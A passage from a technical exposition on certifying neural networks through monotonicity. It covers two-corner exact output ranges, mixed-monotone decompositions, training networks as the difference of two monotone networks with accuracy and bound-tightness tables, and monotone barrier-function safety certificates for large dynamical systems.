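The weights of h can have either sign, so the design isn't confined to convex functions. But it needs special activations, and it can become less accurate as layers are added. Fingerhut and colleagues used pairs of such networks to fit a wavy curve and measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. R² fell from 0.98 with four layers to 0.75 with eight, while ordinary networks stayed close to 1. They had not tuned the training for each design, so better settings might have prevented some of the drop.

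### Exact ranges from two corners

The certified radius of 0.04 is only a quarter of the true one. Monotonicity alone gives the exact answer. Let p be the lowest corner of a box and q the highest. Every x in the box satisfies p ≤ x ≤ q, so a monotone function satisfies

f(p) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(q),

and it reaches both limits. For the small network, f(−1) = 0 and f(1) = 1.25. These two evaluations give the exact range, [0, 1.25], which intervals, CROWN and the triangle relaxation all missed. For the applicant, a short search for the lowest x that still scores 1.02 gives the true radius, 0.16.

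Checking the outputs of an arbitrary ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Once a network is known to be monotone in every feature, the same check takes two runs of the network, however many features and units it has. If the network is monotone in only some features, a verifier can fix those at their lowest or highest values and search over the others. On the COMPAS data, this would reduce the search from 13 features to 9.

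Networks with non-negative weights can also stay monotone when a computer rounds its results. Rounding may make two numbers equal, but it never reverses their order. The same is true of multiplying by a non-negative weight, adding in a fixed order, and applying ReLU or its mirror image. With three significant digits, the output of the small network's original formula falls between x = 0.669 and x = 0.671, while the output of the version with M rises from 1.08 to 1.09.

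The two-corner rule does not apply directly to classifiers with more than two classes, because their robustness depends on the difference between two scores, and the difference of two monotone functions need not be monotone.

### Mixed-monotone functions

A weaker property still allows a proof from two corners. A function f is *mixed-monotone* if there is a *decomposition function* d(x, y) with d(x, x) = f(x) that never falls when x rises and never rises when y rises. For every x in the box from p to q,

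f(x) = d(x, x) ≥ d(p, x) ≥ d(p, q),

and in the same way f(x) ≤ d(q, p). The outputs therefore lie in the interval [d(p, q), d(q, p)].

Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, obtains such an interval from bounds on the Jacobian. Suppose the slope of f is never below −c. Then f(x) + c·x never falls, and f is the difference between this function and c·x. On the small network, c is 1.5 if the program bounds the two units separately. The lowest possible output is then

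f(−1) + 1.5·(−1) − 1.5·1 = −3,

and the highest is 4.25. Both are far worse than the interval bounds of −0.75 and 2. With several features, Meyer's rule picks for each one the end of its range that the midpoint of the slope bounds suggests, and widens the result wherever the slope could have the other sign.

If the derivative bounds determine the sign of every derivative, the output interval is exact without any widening. In the small network, splitting the input at x = 0 achieves this, and evaluating the end points of the two halves gives [0, 0] and [0, 1.25]. The derivative bounds that prove monotonicity therefore also give the exact output range.

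Applying the rule to the whole network at once often gives wide slope bounds, while applying it one layer at a time loses the connection to the network's input. No choice is best for every network, so Meyer's program applies the rule to every run of consecutive layers and keeps the tightest bounds. A network with ten layers has 55 such runs. The method also works for activations that are not monotone, such as SiLU, which is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and falls until x is about −1.28, then rises. To add an activation, a user supplies its formula, its derivative and the points where the derivative is lowest and highest.

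### Training the difference of two monotone networks

Fingerhut and colleagues avoid having to find a decomposition for a finished network. They build the network as

f = g − h,

where g and h are networks with non-negative weights. Then d(x, y) = g(x) − h(y) is a decomposition function, and the outputs on a box lie in

[g(p) − h(q), g(q) − h(p)].

Sorting the small network's terms by sign gives g = 2·ReLU(x) and h = 1.5·ReLU(x − 0.5). For x between −1 and 1, g − h then lies in [0 − 0.75, 2 − 0] = [−0.75, 2], the same bounds that interval arithmetic gives. The two match because, with non-negative weights, each layer of g or h turns the lower limits of its inputs into the lower limits of its outputs, so interval propagation is the same as running the network at the two corners. The new design is as precise as interval arithmetic, but training can make the intervals tight.

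The width of the enclosure is

(g(q) − g(p)) + (h(q) − h(p)),

the total rise of both networks across the box. It depends on the decomposition. With g = f and h = 0, the small network's enclosure is [0, 1.25], which has width 1.25 instead of 2.75.

Fingerhut and colleagues also proved how narrow the enclosure can get. Follow any sequence of inputs from p up to q in which no feature ever falls. At each step f changes by at most the rise of g plus the rise of h, because neither of them can fall. Adding up the steps, the total movement of f along the path, up and down, is at most the width above. The largest such total over all paths is the *total variation* V of f on the box, so

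width ≥ V.

Some decomposition always reaches this limit. Let V(x) be the total variation on the smaller box from p to x, and choose

g(x) = (V(x) + f(x))/2 and h(x) = (V(x) − f(x))/2.

The difference g − h is f. Between two inputs x ≤ x′, V(x) grows by at least as much as f changes, so neither g nor h decreases. The sum g + h is V(x), which is 0 at p and V at q, so the enclosure's width is V. For a monotone function, V(x) equals f(x) − f(p), so the enclosure is exact.

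For other functions, even the best enclosure can be too wide. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example of 1 − |x − 1| for x from 0 to 2, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Its range, [0, 1], has width 1, but its total variation is 2. One decomposition gives the enclosure [−2, 2], and the best one gives [−1, 1].

The training loss is the squared prediction error plus β times the width of the enclosure, so each step needs only three evaluations per example. On a wavy curve with six peaks and troughs, networks trained without the penalty had enclosures 82 percent wider than the range found by sampling. With β = 0.05, the excess was 0.4 percent, which puts the enclosure within 0.5 percent of the total-variation bound, and accuracy did not fall. Raising β to 1 gave no further tightening and reduced R² from 0.98 to 0.94, because the network could shrink its enclosure further only by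 flattening the curve.

The next table compares these networks, without the penalty, to ordinary networks. Accuracy is given as R² averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Layers | Ordinary network | Difference of two monotone networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy curve | 2 | 0.9837 | 0.9858 |
| Wavy curve | 4 | 0.9998 | 0.9895 |
| Wavy curve | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9964 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.9942 | 0.9878 |
| Pendulum | 8 | 0.9931 | 0.9868 |
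| Two connected tanks | 3 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |
| Two connected tanks | 8 | 0.9985 | 0.9984 |

The loss of accuracy is at most about 0.01, but this depended on how the signs were enforced and how the weights were initialized. Setting negative weights to zero every 30 passes through the data left about a third of all weights at zero and lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.76. Using the absolute values of unrestricted numbers as weights avoided this. The starting weights also had to be smaller than usual, because positive weights do not cancel and layer outputs would otherwise grow from layer to layer.

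The tightness of the bounds depended strongly on network depth. For networks fitted to the wavy curve without the penalty, this table gives the width of each method's bounds divided by the sampled range, so a ratio of 1 is perfect.

| Layers | Two corners | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

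α-CROWN is CROWN with optimised slopes. With eight layers, the two-corner enclosure was 5.1 percent wider than α-CROWN's but took 0.2 milliseconds instead of 4.3 seconds. That figure comes from five training runs. In a separate set of ten eight-layer networks, the two-corner enclosure was 19 percent wider than the sampled range, so the 5.1 percent is not very stable. With two layers, the two-corner method was by far the worst.

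Fingerhut and colleagues tested the design only on small regression problems, which were simple formulas and simulations of a pendulum and of two tanks. Each hidden layer of g and h had 32 units. One experiment had 100 inputs, but only two of them had a nonlinear effect on the function being learned. They did not try classification, so it is unknown whether the design could compete with certified training on images.

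### Safety certificates for monotone systems

Monotonicity can also simplify proofs about systems that run for a long time. A system is monotone if raising its current state or input never lowers any component of its next state. In a simple traffic model, for example, adding cars to the road now never reduces the number of cars on any stretch a minute later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* uses this property to prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state, even when only a simulator of the system is available.

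The proof needs a barrier function B that is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones, the reverse of the barrier functions described earlier. In the simplest version, a state with B at or below some threshold δ must always lead to another such state. If every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, a safe monotone system always has a barrier function that is itself monotone. This is because the set of all reachable states and everything below them cannot contain an unsafe state, or the reachable state above it would be unsafe too. A function that is low on this set and high everywhere else is monotone and meets the barrier conditions.

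Once B is monotone, the check needs only corners. Divide the states into boxes, and for a box with lowest corner p and highest corner q require:

if B(p) ≤ δ, then B(next state after q) ≤ δ.

If a state x in the box has B(x) ≤ δ, then B(p) ≤ δ as well, because p ≤ x. The condition therefore applies, and B is at most δ at the state that follows q. The state that follows x is no higher than the state that follows q, so B is at most δ there too. At most two simulator queries therefore cover the infinitely many states in the box.

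The program trains a monotone network as B, with a loss that is zero exactly when all the corner conditions hold. Reaching zero loss therefore completes the proof without a separate verifier. On a model of 13,659 coupled oscillators arranged like a large power grid, the program took 787 seconds and used 13,666 simulator samples. A competing method based on Lipschitz constants ran out of memory, and would have needed at least 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ samples. Another method, which searches for counterexamples, did not finish within 12 hours.

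The number of boxes can still become a problem. In a traffic model with only two road sections, the program had to refine four boxes into 103,000. The large examples use a version of the condition that looks several steps ahead, which works with fewer boxes. For a traffic network with 1,000 sections, it looked 50,000 steps ahead. On that example, the new network design led to a proof in nine minutes, while neither a network with non-negative weights nor one of Sill's min-max type led to a proof within 12 hours.

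The guarantee depends on assumptions that the program does not check. The user has to know that the system is monotone, and a simulator that is not monotone everywhere could invalidate the certificate. The unsafe states must also lie above the safe ones, which suits limits on traffic density or drug concentration but not a temperature that has to stay within a band. Training may also never reach zero loss, in which case whether the system is safe remains unresolved.

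*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) relaxes the first assumption by requiring only the parts of the system to be monotone. The connections between them can turn an increase in one part into a decrease in another. This covers every system in which the effect of each variable on each other variable always has the same sign. In a population model, for example, more predators may always reduce the number of prey, while more prey always increase the number of predators. The program finds a barrier function for each part from corner samples, and a matrix condition on the connections then extends the guarantee to the whole system.

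Image classifiers rarely satisfy assumptions of this kind. Brightening a pixel may make a cat more recognisable in one photograph and less so in another. If the score for "cat" never fell as pixels became brighter, an all-white picture would score at least as high as any photograph of a cat. There are exceptions when a single number has a clear meaning, such as the strength of the fire signal in the wildfire detector. For ordinary photographs, robustness certificates still require certified training followed by a verifier, a fixed Lipschitz constant, or randomised smoothing.
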